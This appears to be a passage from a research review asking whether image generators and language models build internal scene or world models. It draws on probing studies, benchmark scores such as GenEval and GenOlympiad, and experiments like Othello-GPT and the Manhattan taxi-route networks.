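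| Generator | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP |
| SDXL | Two versions of CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two versions of CLIP, and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5-XXL, with CLIP for a summary of the whole prompt |
| FLUX.2-dev | Mistral-3 24B (vision-language model) |
| Lens | GPT-OSS (language model) |
| Boogu-Image-0.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B (vision-language model) |

The explanation based on CLIP therefore applies mostly to older systems, though some recent research still uses those systems. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026), for example, attributes the leakage of properties between objects to CLIP-based encoders.

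A larger encoder still helps, but perhaps not much. The Boogu team kept a one-billion-parameter image network fixed and increased the encoder from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The score on GenEval, which covers colours, counts and positions, rose from 0.603 to 0.648, though none of these models had finished training.

A better encoder isn't enough either. Zhu and colleagues checked how well each encoder separated sentences that differ only in word order, and whether the pictures reflected the difference. The encoders in PixArt and Kolors separated the sentences well, but the models scored only 0.03 and 0.01 on κ, which measures whether pictures change when the meaning does. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.10, although its encoders separated the sentences less well. Its image network is also about 20 times the size of PixArt's, so size may explain some of the difference between them.

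Their fine-tuning experiments on SDXL allow a fairer comparison. On prompts about colour, training the image network raised κ from 0.08 to 0.18, while training the text encoder raised it to 0.13. Neither helped on prompts about height and direction, which had far fewer examples. At least for colour, the encoder's output contained information that the image network had not been using.

### How a small generator places a square above a circle

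The most detailed study of how the encoder affects the image network is *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, by Wang, Fan and Pan (2026). They made 10,000 simple pictures, each with a red shape and a blue one on a grey background, and captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". They then trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on these pictures, using four different encoders. Two were T5-XXL and CLIP. The third had no language training and gave each word a fixed random vector, plus a signal for the word's place in the sentence. The fourth was the same but without that signal.

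The table gives results for the largest image network. For the last column, the researchers inserted "the" before the second object, where it never appeared in the training captions.

| Text encoder | Colours on the right shapes | Arrangement correct | Arrangement correct with "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with word position | 85.5% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5-XXL | 82.0% | 80.8% | 49.8% |
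| CLIP | 77.2% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Random vectors without word position | 41.5% | 20.7% | 20.7% |

The last row shows how a generator performs when it receives a true bag of words, with no information about word order. The same words fit two pairings of colour and shape and two placements of the objects. Guessing at random would get the pairing right about half the time, and both the pairing and the placement right about a quarter of the time. The results are close to those rates.

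CLIP did far better. Its word vectors evidently contain enough information about word order for an image network to learn which shape goes where, at least with three shapes, two colours and a few sentence patterns. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the encoder explanation, that CLIP discards word order entirely.

With random vectors, the image network learned to work in two stages. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. One head in an early layer compared each cell's position in the picture with the relation word:

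score = (W_q · position) · (W_k · relation)

where W_q and W_k are learned weights. As a toy version, let the top-left cell be at (−1, 1) and the bottom-right cell at (1, −1), and let "above" be (0, 1) and "left" (−1, 0). For "above and to the left", the two words add up to (−1, 1). The top-left cell then scores 2, the bottom-left and top-right cells score 0, and the bottom-right cell scores −2. The real head produced smooth gradients of this kind, and its map for "below and right" was the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". It was active from the first denoising step, before there was anything to see in the picture.

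The head's output marked the cells where the first object should go. A head two layers later used that mark to direct those cells' attention to the word for the first shape, mostly between the fourth and eighth of 14 steps, and the shape appeared there.

When Wang and colleagues cut the first head off from the relation words, the share of correct arrangements fell from 67% to 33%. Cutting the second head off from the shape words reduced the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had almost no effect. Artificially supplying the first head's output was also enough to make the marked cells attend to the word "square".

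The network trained with T5 worked differently, because T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector. Hiding the relation words from the image network had little effect. Hiding the second shape word badly damaged shapes, colours and arrangement, because the image network was getting the relation from that word's vector. The researchers estimated the part of the vector that represented "lower left", subtracted it, and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours.

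This also explains why adding "the" reduced accuracy so much. The extra word changes T5's vector for the second shape, and the change happens to overlap with the directions that represent spatial relations. In pictures 128 pixels wide, the first object ended up an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second, although the average over all prompts should have been about zero. Reversing the sentence or using a synonym for a colour also reduced accuracy sharply.

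The network trained with CLIP also got the relation mainly from the second shape word, which fits how CLIP encodes each word using only that word and the ones before it. After two attention heads were disabled, the network's placement of the shapes was little better than chance. Unlike the T5 version, it performed well on prompts containing "the".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be the bottleneck for spatial relations in real generators. Their results only partly support this, because the fault lay in a mismatch between the encoder and the image network. Adding "the" to a caption did not make T5 lose the relation, but the image network had learned to find it in a way that worked only for the training captions. More varied training captions would probably have prevented this.

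The results may also not carry over to large generators. In PixArt-Sigma, a full-sized model, the researchers got enough correct pictures to analyze for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. For "A dog is on the left of a human", the information was mostly in the relation words but also in the nouns, a mixture of the two mechanisms.

Neither mechanism requires depth, because the gradients cover the flat grid and "above" in these pictures means higher up in the image. A generator could therefore follow spatial prompts perfectly using only a two-dimensional layout of the picture.

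### Tests that leave language out

The simplest way to test whether the text encoder causes all scene errors is to look for them in unconditional generation, which uses no prompt. Kamb and Ganguli's small networks drew three-legged trousers without a prompt. StyleGAN's bedrooms, also made without prompts, could be turned into depth maps, so a generator can learn about depth without language. No one seems to have measured vanishing points and shadows in unprompted pictures from a large generator.

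Inpainting, or filling in part of an existing picture, usually involves a prompt, but the prompt is nearly irrelevant because the correct result depends on the surrounding pixels. Generators filled mirrors with geometrically wrong reflections, errors that the text encoder can't explain. But FLUX.1-Kontext usually got the direction right when it added shadows to photographs.

**Layout and depth conditioning** replaces part of the text prompt with a more exact description. Giving Stable Diffusion 2.1 the outlines of buildings made its vanishing points more accurate but left many errors. Jeong and colleagues gave their small generators the number of spheres as a code instead of a sentence, but the generators were still poor at drawing the right number when trained on too few pictures.

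Image editing removes less of the problem because the instruction still passes through an encoder. But Nano Banana usually matched actions to the right subjects in a starting picture, so its encoder must pass on which subject does what.

Roles, such as who is chasing whom, still need a test of this kind. Researchers could give a generator a rough layout with a mouse behind a cat, and a prompt that names both animals and mentions a chase but doesn't say which one is chasing. If the generator drew the mouse running forwards and the cat looking back in alarm, that would show it can draw the unusual scene, so its failures with ordinary prompts would have to start before the drawing stage.

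### Which errors the encoder can explain

An encoder can cause an error only if the prompt contained the information that the picture gets wrong.

| Error | Could the encoder cause it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | Yes | Only word order separates the two scenes |
| Swapped colours | Yes | The same words fit both pictures |
| Wrong number of objects | Sometimes | The number is in the prompt, but often reaches the image network |
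| Two vanishing points for parallel streets | No | The prompt doesn't give the angles of walls |
| Shadows that imply different suns | No | "A sunny day" doesn't say where each shadow falls |

Counting is the least clear case. Yue and Vance found that a predictor could roughly order large numbers from the output of a text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the generator hardly responded to those numbers. This suggests that the counting errors come from the image network. But a predictor that can tell 12 from 25 may still confuse 19 with 20, so the encoder could be responsible for some of the near misses.

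For roles and colours, the table shows only that the encoder could be at fault. To find out whether it was, a researcher would need to probe its output for the prompt that failed. If the probe recovers the right roles but the picture reverses them, the image network either failed to use them or produced the more familiar scene despite them.

The errors in the last two rows bear most directly on whether image generators have a world model. Better text encoders should do the least to fix them, so these errors are a useful check on claims that newer generators understand scenes better.

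### Whether reading and drawing are separate

Sorting errors into those from the text encoder and those from the image network assumes a boundary that the system may not have. In generators such as FLUX.2, text and image vectors pass through the same transformer and change each other at every layer, so the generator keeps processing the text after the encoder has finished. Wang and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. The relation between the shapes accounted for about 12% of the variation in T5's vector for the second shape, but 21% after the image network first processed it.

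Some newer systems also move part of the drawing into the language model. In *VoT* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes a plan of the objects and their layout in a code of discrete symbols before a diffusion transformer produces any pixels. The researchers trained the code so that the language model can interpret it and it still keeps the visual detail the picture needs. If the picture then shows a chair in front of a table, that placement may have come from the vision-language model, so looking for a scene model only in the image network could miss it.

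The objection is right about where a scene model might be, but the boundary between the text encoder and the image network is still a sensible place to put a probe, even if the image network continues to interpret the prompt. *Boogu-Image-0.1* points out that most developers keep the text encoder frozen while the image network trains, so in those systems the two parts were not trained together. The image network also can't recover anything the encoder leaves out, except what it can infer from typical scenes.

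A written-out plan may make errors easier to trace. If the plan puts the mouse behind the cat and the picture shows the reverse, the diffusion transformer failed to follow the plan. If the plan already has their positions wrong, the transformer may have followed it accurately.

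## Whether larger and newer generators make more coherent scenes

Image generators have become much better at drawing what people ask for, possibly because they are gradually learning to represent scenes. The cause is hard to isolate because developers rarely change one thing at a time. A new release may have a larger image network, more training pictures, better captions, a different text encoder, training on human feedback and a language model that plans the picture or rewrites the prompt. Some of these changes would improve the pictures without affecting how the image network represents a scene.

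### Comparisons that change one thing

*Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of the Infinity generator, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters and the same text encoder. Infinity is a transformer, not a diffusion model, and predicts a coarse version of the picture followed by increasingly fine ones. The scores below come from two automatic benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, and run from 0 to 1.

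| Test | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects (GenEval) | 0.590 | 0.765 |
| Number of objects (GenEval) | 0.597 | 0.778 |
| Left, right, above, under (GenEval) | 0.270 | 0.578 |
| Flat spatial relations (T2I-CompBench++) | 0.240 | 0.365 |
| Relations in depth (T2I-CompBench++) | 0.406 | 0.414 |

The larger version of Infinity was much better at placing objects on the flat picture but hardly better at relations in depth. A better model of space should improve both. However, the depth test may be insensitive, since all six generators in the study scored between 0.341 and 0.414 on it. The two versions also came out in different years, so they may differ in training as well as size.

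The text encoder mattered less in a stricter comparison. For *Mamoda2.5* (2026), a ByteDance team trained four versions of a generator from scratch on the same data, using two text encoders and two ways of feeding the text into the image network. All four scored between 65.5 and 68.5 out of 100 on GenEval. In another test, starting from the weights of an existing video generator instead of random weights raised the score from 70.8 to 83.3 after the same number of training steps. The earlier training evidently helped more than changing the encoder did. In Imagen, however, Saharia and colleagues had found that the encoder's size mattered more than the image network's.

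### General rules or similar examples

More training data could teach a generator a general rule, or just give it more examples to imitate. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* tests which happens with videos of simple moving shapes, because the laws of motion determine exactly how the shapes should move. The researchers trained diffusion transformers with 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. In the simplest task, a network received three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and had to generate the rest.

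When the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training videos, larger networks trained on more data made smaller errors. The average error in the ball's speed fell from 0.022 for the smallest network with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter network with the most. This left little room for improvement, since measuring speeds from correct videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same large network had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error within the range. More data did not reliably reduce this error. For a medium-sized network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

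The mistakes suggest that the networks were imitating similar training videos. One network, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball turn round. The researchers think it had matched the slow ball to videos of balls going the other way. Another network was trained on videos of red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, when the opening frames showed a red square or a blue ball, it turned the square into a ball or the ball into a square.

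The networks were better at combining familiar objects in new ways. In a harder task, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept 10 for testing and trained the largest network on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal after training on 6 combinations, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. The researchers credit the variety of combinations, but the sets with more combinations also contained more videos, which could also explain the improvement.

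A still-image generator could improve in the same way. With more training pictures, more arrangements of lamps and furniture would resemble something it had seen, so its shadows would get better even if it never learned a general rule about light. The comparison is limited because these were small networks trained on flat shapes. A generator that fails outside its training range could also still have a local world model of the kind that Li and colleagues describe. The researchers note that scientists took centuries to work out the laws of motion.

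### Why progress can look sudden

A generator may seem to learn suddenly how to compose scenes. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) explains how this can happen without any sudden change inside the network. Diffusion models trained on an artificial task first memorised their training data, then learned to generalise to one concept after another, starting with those closest to the data. Drawing a new combination required several of these skills at once, so their success rates multiplied. If a picture needs four skills, raising the success rate of each from 50% to 90% raises the chance that all four work together from about 6% to 66%.

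Results from current generators fit this pattern. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 requirements. A requirement is an object, a property, a number or a relation. People checked each requirement separately. The last column below is a calculation of how many whole prompts a generator would get right if it met each requirement independently at its average rate.

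| Generator | Requirements met | Whole prompts correct | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30% |
| Nano Banana | 84.4% | 31.0% | 36% |

From SDXL to Nano Banana, the share of requirements met nearly doubled, while the share of prompts with every requirement met rose sevenfold. Multiplying the chances of meeting each requirement accounts for most of that sevenfold rise, so we don't need to assume that newer generators started to plan whole scenes.

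### Size and position scores

GenEval's position test uses prompts that place one object left of, right of, above or under another. The scores below come from *Mamoda2.5* and *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which describes an open generator.

| Generator | Parameters in the image network | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| Sana | 0.6 billion | 0.21 |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 0.15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.20 |
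| HiDream-I1-Full | 17 billion | 0.60 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 0.76 |
| Nucleus-Image | 17 billion, about 2 billion active at a time | 0.85 |

FLUX.1-dev is 20 times the size of Sana but doesn't make more coherent scenes, so size alone isn't enough. The comparison between the two versions of Infinity suggests that size can help when other things are roughly equal.

Captions are a plausible cause of the difference. A generator can hardly learn what "to the left of" means if its captions rarely mention where things are. Nucleus-Image's developers stored captions of several lengths for their 700 million pictures, and the medium-length ones cover spatial relations. They also replaced web captions that didn't match their pictures well. They did not use feedback training, so a high position score doesn't require it. But they changed many things at once and did not test the captions' effect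 separately.

Rewriting the prompt can raise the score as much as using a new generator does. HunyuanVideo, a video generator that can also make still pictures, scored 0.43 on position with the original prompts and 0.66 with rewritten ones. Another such generator, VInO, went from 0.21 to 0.65. Published comparisons may therefore credit the image generator with gains that came from a language model rewriting the prompt. When Kamath and colleagues tested Qwen-Image themselves, it scored 81.4 out of 100 on GenEval without rewriting and 87.2 with it, close to the published figure of 87.

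### What GenEval can still measure

The rise in overall GenEval scores since 2023 understates how much generators have improved. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight generators. GenEval's automatic scores were within about 3 points of the human ones for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but for Nano Banana the automatic score was 75.4 out of 100 and the human score was 93.1. GenEval uses an older object detector and works out positions from rectangles drawn around the objects, so it is likely to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, where the two rectangles overlap.

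With rewritten prompts, people scored the four newest generators between 94.8 and 96.7, so *GenEval* can no longer separate them. People accepted 73.1% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures with the original prompts and 95.3% with the rewritten ones. The image network was the same for both, so it could already draw most of the arrangements it had got wrong with the original prompts.

These arrangements are simple, however, with at most four objects of a kind and only two-dimensional positions, so a generator could handle them without any record of depth. GenEval 2 adds "in front of", "behind", actions such as chasing, and counts up to seven. The newest generators did well on objects and properties but often got counts, positions and actions wrong. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions 60% of the time.

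### The hardest prompts

GenOlympiad, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, comes closer to testing geometry. Its 801 prompts cover nine categories, including spatial reasoning (perspective and unfolding solid objects) and physical consistency (gravity, optics and stress). In one prompt, the generator has to draw a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. In another, it has to draw water jets at different heights, which should land in different places.

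Hu and colleagues avoid asking a vision-language model directly whether such a picture is right:

1. The model answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains a compass. If any answer is no, the score is zero.
2. For 557 of the prompts, the system then draws guide lines or boxes on the picture. For the compass, it extends the line of the needle and outlines the sun.
3. The model checks whether the lines are in the right place, and the system tries again if they are not.
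4. An ordinary program decides whether the requirement is met, for example by testing whether the needle's line crosses the sun.

On hard questions that needed this procedure, its answers matched people's 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the model answered directly. If the system can't place the lines, it drops the prompt from that generator's score. This happened more often with weaker generators, so the generators were not all scored on the same prompts.

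The strict score below is the percentage of prompts for which a picture met every hard requirement.

| Generator | Overall | Spatial | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 8.1 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 10.1 |

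Nano Banana Pro has the highest overall score of any image generator, but it fails more than three quarters of these deliberately difficult prompts.

The GPT-Image series is the best evidence here that newer generators are getting better at geometry. Its strict spatial score rose from 1.3 to 18.4, and its relaxed score, which gives credit for partly correct pictures, rose from 12.2 to 34.6. Physical consistency improved much less. GPT-Image-2.5 was slightly behind FLUX.2 klein 9B, a small open generator that did far worse overall, on the strict score for physical consistency, but ahead of it on the relaxed score. OpenAI has disclosed little about what changed between versions, so some of the spatial gains could come from a language model that plans the picture.

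Larger open generators did not score noticeably higher than smaller ones in the same family. Versions of Sana with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters scored 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0, and the two sizes of FLUX.2 klein both scored 2.9. These prompts are so hard for small generators that a real difference between them might not show.

### Gains from outside the image network

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol drew the pictures itself by writing code for a web page. Comparing the two tests gives a rough idea of which problems a better prompt can solve. "Hidden calculation" refers to prompts that require working something out, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131.

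| Strict score | GPT-Image-2.5, original prompts | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden calculation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| Overall | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The score on hidden calculation rises because a language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives make 131 and put those numbers in the prompt, so the image generator no longer has to do the sum. The physical score probably tripled for a similar reason. If the new prompt describes where each jet of water lands, the generator can draw the result without representing gravity. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out the same ambiguity in video, where an apple may fall because the model represents the physics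 or because the prompt described the fall.

Rewriting the prompts did not improve spatial reasoning. The drop from 18.4 to 12.5 is probably not meaningful, because the categories average about 90 prompts and the difference amounts to roughly five pictures. The relaxed score barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3. For hidden calculation and physical consistency, GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts did about as well as the code, but for spatial reasoning it did less than half as well, although both approaches involved the same language model. Either the image generator is bad at carrying out a geometric plan, or a sentence is a bad way to convey one, since it is easy to write "three-point perspective" but tedious to specify where every edge of a building goes.

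Code can specify exactly that. GPT-6 Astra, which also drew by writing code, had the highest overall score, 40.5, but its spatial score was only 26.7. Being able to use explicit coordinates therefore does not guarantee that a system will work out the right ones. The pictures from both code-writing models also looked worse, scoring 4.61 on a ten-point scale of visual quality, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

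Checking the picture afterwards can help more than rewriting the prompt. *EPIC* describes a system that turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, checks the picture for each one using object detectors and depth estimates, and then edits the picture or generates a new one. With FLUX.2 klein 9B as the generator, this raised the automatic score for whole prompts on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%, using an average of 13.6 runs of the image model per prompt. Generating 32 pictures and keeping the one that a scoring model rated highest reached only 41.6%. The generator's weights never changed, and the list of objects and their relations, which is the sort of thing a scene model would contain, was stored in the program around the generator.

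Commercial products may increasingly work this way. A user could reasonably conclude that the whole system has a model of the scene, but its better pictures would not be evidence that the image network itself has one.

### Whether depth signals improve with the pictures

No study seems to have tracked how accurately depth can be read from a generator's activations as the generator improves. Existing results come from different probes and different pictures, so they can't simply be compared by date. Du and colleagues' adapters failed on a version of StyleGAN that made poor pictures, which suggests some connection between picture quality and depth. In Ding's results on camera direction, however, the newer Stable Diffusion 3 did worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 outside the range of the training views.

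To settle the question, researchers could train generators of different sizes on the same pictures and captions, then measure both the depth signal and the errors in the finished pictures. A more accurate depth signal alone would not favour either side, because a better generator probably encodes pictures better in every respect. The two sides disagree about how the errors should change as the depth signal improves.

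If generators compose pictures from an internal description of the scene, the ones with more accurate depth should draw more accurate perspective, even in unusual rooms. Editing the depth of a chair should also change its size and position more reliably in larger generators. If generators instead rely on surface statistics, errors should shrink faster for things that appear more often in the training pictures. Tiled floors should improve before mirrors, and strange scenes should improve only once similar ones appear in the training data.

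Progress has been uneven in roughly this second way. DALL·E 2 already drew accurate floors, but much newer systems still have difficulty with mirrors, and Giroux and colleagues found no clear improvement in the direction of light over a period in which generators became much better at following prompts. This is only modest evidence that generators rely on surface statistics, because a generator might represent only some parts of a scene. If generators represented depth accurately but not light, larger ones would improve in perspective but not in shadows.

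## The same dispute about language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. They have no direct access to the places and events that the text describes, so researchers disagree about whether they represent a world or only regularities of language. In the cleanest experiments, researchers replace ordinary language with sequences from a world they know completely, such as a board game or a city's streets. They train the same kind of network on these sequences and compare what it has learned with that world.

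### A board inferred from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, with no description of the board or the rule for flipping discs. Even so, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was just 0.02% for a version whose training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

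The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20%, compared with about 27% on a randomised network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% on the randomised network.

To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Unnatural activations can mislead, as in Grant and colleagues' small network, but they are unlikely to produce the correct list of moves repeatedly by accident.

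Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour, whereas the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose one activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight can convert the activation to "black". Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method had. A researcher could make the same mistake with image generators by probing for the direction of light relative to the room if the network records it relative to each surface.

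A board is also less trivial to find than a depth map. Part of the board is easy to read from the moves, since a square is occupied once someone has played there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a simplified board on which no disc flips. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between the simplified board's accuracy and a perfect score, so the network must have computed most of the flips. Chen and colleagues' depth probe had no comparable baseline. Depth is also close to what an image generator outputs, because a network such as MiDaS can estimate it from the finished picture. Othello-GPT outputs only the next move, which doesn't determine the board because different boards can have the same legal moves.

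Othello also has a known true state to check against, unlike a generated room. A short program can work out the board after any list of moves, and which moves should become legal after an edit.

The Othello result is therefore stronger evidence of a world model than any of the depth experiments, but it doesn't automatically carry over to image generators. Legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so a network that predicts them almost perfectly is very likely tracking the board in some form. A picture of a room can look right for many reasons other than the generator having a model of the room. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but adds that calling the representation a world model does not by itself justify claims about a broader understanding.

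### Local rules and patches

The probes and edits do not show how Othello-GPT works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model seems to combine many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just played A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules then correct it in later layers. The post also describes neurons that respond to particular patterns of discs and affect the probability of a single move. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

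The team thought the network probably has only this collection of rules, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. Some readers of the post replied that a network like this may have to work this way, because the obvious way to calculate the board is to process up to 60 moves in order, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. One reader pointed out that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs a long series of local checks. If the checks happened all at once, an observer could mistake them for unrelated rules.

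These rules are the closest parallel to the patches in Kamb and Ganguli's account of image generation. In both cases, many small local computations produce a result that is mostly right overall. But Othello-GPT's local rules build a record of the whole board that later layers use, as the edits show, while the patch formula has no such record. So finding local rules inside an image generator would not show that it lacks a description of the scene. Researchers would also need to test whether the rules help build one.

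Having too few layers is also a weaker explanation for a diffusion model's errors, because the model typically runs the same network many times and can pass information from one step to the next through the unfinished picture.

Othello-GPT also seems to combine its internal representation of the board with shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, the network may identify legal moves without representing every disc. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.112 errors. An image generator might similarly combine a representation of the scene with shortcuts.

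### Maps and dates from text

Evidence from large language models is less controlled. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats these representations as the same kind of structure as Othello-GPT's representation of the board, on a larger scale.

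The obvious objection is that the text already contains the map. Suppose the number of times that two towns appear together in text halves with every 100 kilometres between them, starting from 1,600:

mentions = 1,600 × (1/2)^(distance/100)

If A and B appear together 800 times, B and C 400 times, and A and C 200 times, the distances are 100, 200 and 300 kilometres. So the towns lie on a straight line, with B between A and C. Anyone could recover this map from a table of counts, so finding it in a network's activations doesn't show that the network did much more than summarise the table.

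*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) raises a related objection to research on games, maps and large language models: the tasks are so complex that it is hard to say which statistics produce the geometry that researchers find. This objection is mainly about where the map came from. A network that learned a map from word counts could still use it to answer questions about directions. It would then have a map in every sense that matters for those questions, but a probe alone can't show that the network uses the map.

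The same objection partly applies to depth in pictures, because the cues for depth are in the pixels. However, a language model can store the coordinates of Paris once, since they never change, while an image generator has to compute the distance of a bed for each new picture. It could still do so from simple cues such as height in the frame.

### A street map that looked incoherent

A network can make almost perfect predictions without having learned much about its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

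In their main experiment, they trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as "north, north-east, east". One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection.

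The researchers then used a test they call compression, which Brodjian and colleagues later cited in their work on moving discs. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The networks often failed this test. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a much more accurate map, so a few random errors could not explain the result.

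Detours exposed the same weakness. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of a network's turns with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability, the first two networks almost never completed a valid route. The random-walk network kept completing valid routes until detours became very frequent. The researchers concluded that all three networks had incoherent maps.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the third. The first two columns of results below come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues, who counted an intersection as readable if they could identify it at least 90% of the time.

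| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% adversarial detours | Intersections readable | Next intersection predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The random-walk network has an accurate map and uses it. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the activations for the taxi's current intersection and added those for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then produced the turn that led from that intersection to the destination. The rate was 8% when they used random intersections and 0% without an edit.

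The network's mistakes came mainly from misrepresenting its current position. It represents more than 4,000 intersections in a space too small to keep them all separate, so their activations overlap. On long journeys far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and noise can make the signal for a wrong one stronger. Such journeys were very rare in training, where rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test. When the researchers repeatedly strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A sizeable gap remains, though repeatedly adding one signal may be too crude to correct every error.

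This network is a real example of the faulty ray tracer, with a good internal model but bad output. An image generator that draws a floor and a counter with different horizons might likewise contain a correct description of the room that some layers fail to use. But the two networks trained on shortest routes had bad maps as well as bad behaviour. Errors are therefore evidence about the internal model, though not enough to establish what it is like.

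The parallel with perspective fails in two ways. First, Manhattan is the same in every training route, so the network can learn one map and reuse it, while each picture has its own scene. Second, the random-walk network failed mostly on journeys unlike those in its training, but DALL·E 2 drew inconsistent perspective in ordinary kitchens, so its mistakes are harder to blame on unfamiliar conditions.

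An image generator might learn more about space from pictures taken from random positions, even if it learned less about what users want. Networks that saw random walks learned the streets better than those that saw efficient routes. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games mostly failed. In both cases the random dataset was also far larger, which may explain part of the difference. Photographs resemble the efficient routes, because people hold cameras roughly level and point them at things worth seeing.

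### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

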